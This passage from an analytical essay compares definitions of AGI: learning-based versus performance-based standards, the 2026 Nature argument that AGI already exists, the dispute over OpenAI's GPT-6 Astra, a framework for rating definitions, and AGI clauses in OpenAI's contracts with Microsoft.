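The well-educated adult standard falls between definitions based on performance and those based on learning efficiency. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly test skills a system already has but also require a functioning long-term memory, and Morris and colleagues require the ability to learn new tasks. A system that knows a great deal but learns slowly would therefore fail some definitions that are mainly about performance.

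HLMI may not exclude slow learners, even though "every task" includes learning new software within days, because the definition covers what is feasible. In its questions about single tasks, the 2023 survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year. If the same test applied to HLMI, a machine that needed an enormous training run for each new job could qualify, as long as the result was cheaper than a person.

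### If AGI is a learner

An AGI that meets the definition in the bottom right of the table might fail every test written for adults when it is first finished. It would know no law or chemistry, and nobody would hire it. People easily accept that a child can be intelligent without knowing these things, but it would be strange for a company to announce that it had built AGI and present a system that was worse at almost everything than its older products.

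Suppose developers complete such a system in January 2030. It can learn any of 500 office jobs in 200 hours of instruction, and it then does that job better and more cheaply than the people who do it now. These figures are invented. One copy taking the courses in turn, day and night, would need 100,000 hours and finish in mid-2041. If 500 copies each took one course, they would all finish in just over eight days, but each would know only one job unless someone found a way to merge what they had learned.

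This AGI arrived in January 2030 under a learning definition and in 2041 under a performance definition that requires one system to have all the skills. An office-only version of full automation requires that machines could be built for each occupation, so it was also met in 2030, at most eight days later. The effects on employment would depend on the copies and the companies that bought them, whichever date people chose for AGI.

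Large effects could also come long before AGI, because a system that learns slowly can still cost less than a human worker. A definition based on learning efficiency is therefore a poor guide to when automation will begin. It is more useful for work that no one can train a system for in advance, such as responding to a new disease in its first weeks, when there are no worked examples.

Definitions based on learning also change what counts as progress. Training a model on examples from twenty more occupations brings it closer to OpenAI's definition but may not improve its ability to learn a twenty-first. Under learning-based definitions, trends in what systems can already do, such as METR's time horizons, are therefore weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, and better learning methods matter more.

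Past progress may have depended less on such methods. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. The researchers thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least with half the algorithmic progress or half the researcher effort. The differences were modest, and some respondents seem to have misunderstood the question. Still, anyone who extends the past trend to a new kind of learner assumes that computing power will produce one, or that the methods will improve fast enough.

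Researchers are divided on whether today's methods are enough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article in Romanian, reports a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person, including work it was not originally trained for. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. But 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers, which shows that people can think a breakthrough is needed without expecting AGI to be far off.

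### The case that AGI is already here

In the same poll, 22% of the researchers said that AGI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the fullest argument for a similar view, writing that "the evidence is clear". The group includes two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist.

They judge machines as people judge one another. We talk to a new colleague, see what she can do and become more confident of her general intelligence as the evidence builds up, without giving her one decisive test. Erika Johnson, who summarized the argument for the University of California, describes three tiers of such evidence. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent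 creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think that leading language models have reached the first two tiers. They argue that it would be inconsistent to require the third tier of a machine, because very few people reach it and we don't conclude that everyone else lacks general intelligence. They also treat many human characteristics as inessential. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems with general intelligence exist.

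This argument has an advantage over demanding definitions because most people meet its standard. The goat herder who would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test has no trouble with conversation and practical reasoning.

The argument is weaker where it infers ability from performance. Solving doctoral problems is good evidence that a person can learn and remember, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics without being able to store new memories. Holding people and machines to the same standard may therefore require different evidence from each.

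A supporter could answer that memory isn't essential. Someone with severe amnesia who can still reason and converse seems to have general intelligence, even if he can't live alone. That reply justifies using the word "intelligence", but it makes the conclusion less interesting to an employer who hoped AGI would be able to learn a job.

*Turing cycles*, a 2026 blog post, disputes some details of the *Nature* argument but objects more to its question, and points out that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The slip is harmless if AGI only means general intelligence in an artificial system, but many people use the term for a system that could replace most workers or speed up all of science. Evidence that a machine reasons broadly does not show that it can do either.

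An older Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, had already set a low threshold. It compares early general-purpose language models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer. Modern computers are far faster and more reliable, but historians still call ENIAC the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could be programmed for many kinds of calculation. The essay predicts that people will likewise recognize those language models as the first AGIs, however crude they look later. The comparison shows that the first example of a technology can perform poorly, but it doesn't establish that language models are AGIs. ENIAC's generality came from identifiable features, such as conditional instructions, and no such feature marks the point at which a model becomes generally intelligent.

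### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without officially calling it AGI. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally thinks "we're there". Live Science quotes him predicting that people will look back and date AGI's creation to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

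Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he had said the same in March, about six months before Astra came out. Brockman repeated Huang's claim and wrote that the "AGI era" was beginning, whether one dated it to this model, the last one or the next one. It's hard to see what evidence could count against such a flexible claim.

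Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) also reports the reply of Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry's claims. Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and called the declaration an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He published his own ten-point definition and said that Astra met only one or two of the points. His complaint about Huang is fair, but his verdict on Astra depends on his list of ten points, and someone who accepts the *Nature* argument would reject that list regardless of how Astra scored.

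Business Standard splits the definition in OpenAI's Charter into two requirements, that a system be capable across many kinds of work and that it do the work without a person directing every step. Astra has improved on the second requirement. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows.

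Those figures don't show whether Astra meets the Charter's definition, because they are shares of tasks completed and the definition requires the system to outperform humans. Whether 41.4% is a good score depends on how experienced office workers would do under the same conditions. The tasks would also need to cover most economically valuable work, which includes nursing, construction and other jobs that aren't done at a computer.

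Other definitions give clearer answers. Astra can't wire a house, so it is not HLMI by itself. HLMI allows many machines, but in 2023 researchers expected it to be another 17 years before machines could do the wiring. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard would require Astra to beat the top tenth of professionals in every desk job, and the office-task scores are a long way from showing that. By the *Nature* argument, Astra is almost certainly AGI, since weaker models already qualified.

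Learning definitions are harder to apply. With its normal memory, Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's small games in fewer moves than typical people. This is the best evidence so far for putting a machine on the right-hand side of the table. But those games don't test continual learning, so where Astra belongs depends on whether quick learning within one task is enough.

### One claim and six approaches

Aguilera Briones has built a procedure for disputes of this kind, called DAF-AGI. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

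- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test
- whether it requires success in many different fields
- whether it says if the system must act autonomously
- whether it specifies whom or what the system has to match
- whether its meaning stays the same over time

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, what interests were behind it, who certifies the verdict, and who can check it. There is no total score, because a total could hide that the company that benefits from a precise definition also wrote it.

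Aguilera Briones then takes one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and asks what each approach to AGI makes of it:

| What the approach counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | "Better than people at many tasks" | Can be certified, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of workers | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
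| Position on a scale | Morris and colleagues' levels | "Emerging", so not yet |
| A full profile of human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues' test | No, because of gaps such as memory |
| Efficiency in learning skills | Chollet's definition | No, because of low scores on new puzzles |
| No single threshold | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Declines to answer yes or no |

Only the first approach can certify the claim. The claim requires a system to outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, and whoever makes it can choose those tasks after seeing the results. It sounds stronger than it is because Hendrycks and colleagues' definition also refers to "a well-educated adult" but requires the system to match the adult in all ten abilities. A system could beat the adult at essays, algebra and translation, yet forget everything she told it within a day.

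Someone who accepts the claim could reply that the stricter definitions are too demanding, because a system that does most of an educated adult's work shouldn't also need an adult's memory to count as AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has merit but considers it an argument for choosing one definition over another, which its supporters should make openly.

The result of one yes out of six is less decisive than it seems. One person chose the approaches, wrote the claim and gave the ratings, and no independent raters have tried to reproduce the ratings, as the study acknowledges. The claim is also a reconstruction, not something a particular person said. The *Nature* argument is harder to dismiss because its tiers of evidence are explicit and it doesn't depend on selecting tasks where machines do better than people.

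The verdicts also rely on sources from 2024 and 2025, which are now out of date. The "no" on learning efficiency is based on low scores in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, and Astra's results on the newer games remove that reason. A supporter of learning definitions who still says no in late 2026 needs another reason, such as the lack of any test of learning over weeks.

### AGI in contracts

For several years, a declaration of AGI could also have had large financial consequences. OpenAI put AGI clauses into multibillion-dollar investment deals with Microsoft and Amazon, according to *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, a Greek article on Reporter.gr that relays the *Financial Times*.

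Aguilera Briones uses public reports and company announcements to trace OpenAI's terms with Microsoft. Under the terms from 2019, OpenAI would make the initial decision that it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to its models through the Azure cloud service would last until AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

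Under the October terms, OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the definition, because a declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft's exclusive rights. A panel applying the Charter's wording would have had to decide how much of the economy counts as "most" and whether work that still needs a supervisor qualifies. The companies have not said publicly whether such difficulties led them to change the terms.

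According to Reporter.gr, Brockman now describes AGI as more of a mission than a milestone and says that everyone defines it differently. If he had said "we're there" in October 2025, it would have raised the question of whether OpenAI was about to start the verification process. Eleven months later, much less depended on his remark. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate a threshold that no longer suited them, but a government that had copied it into law would have had no part in the negotiation.
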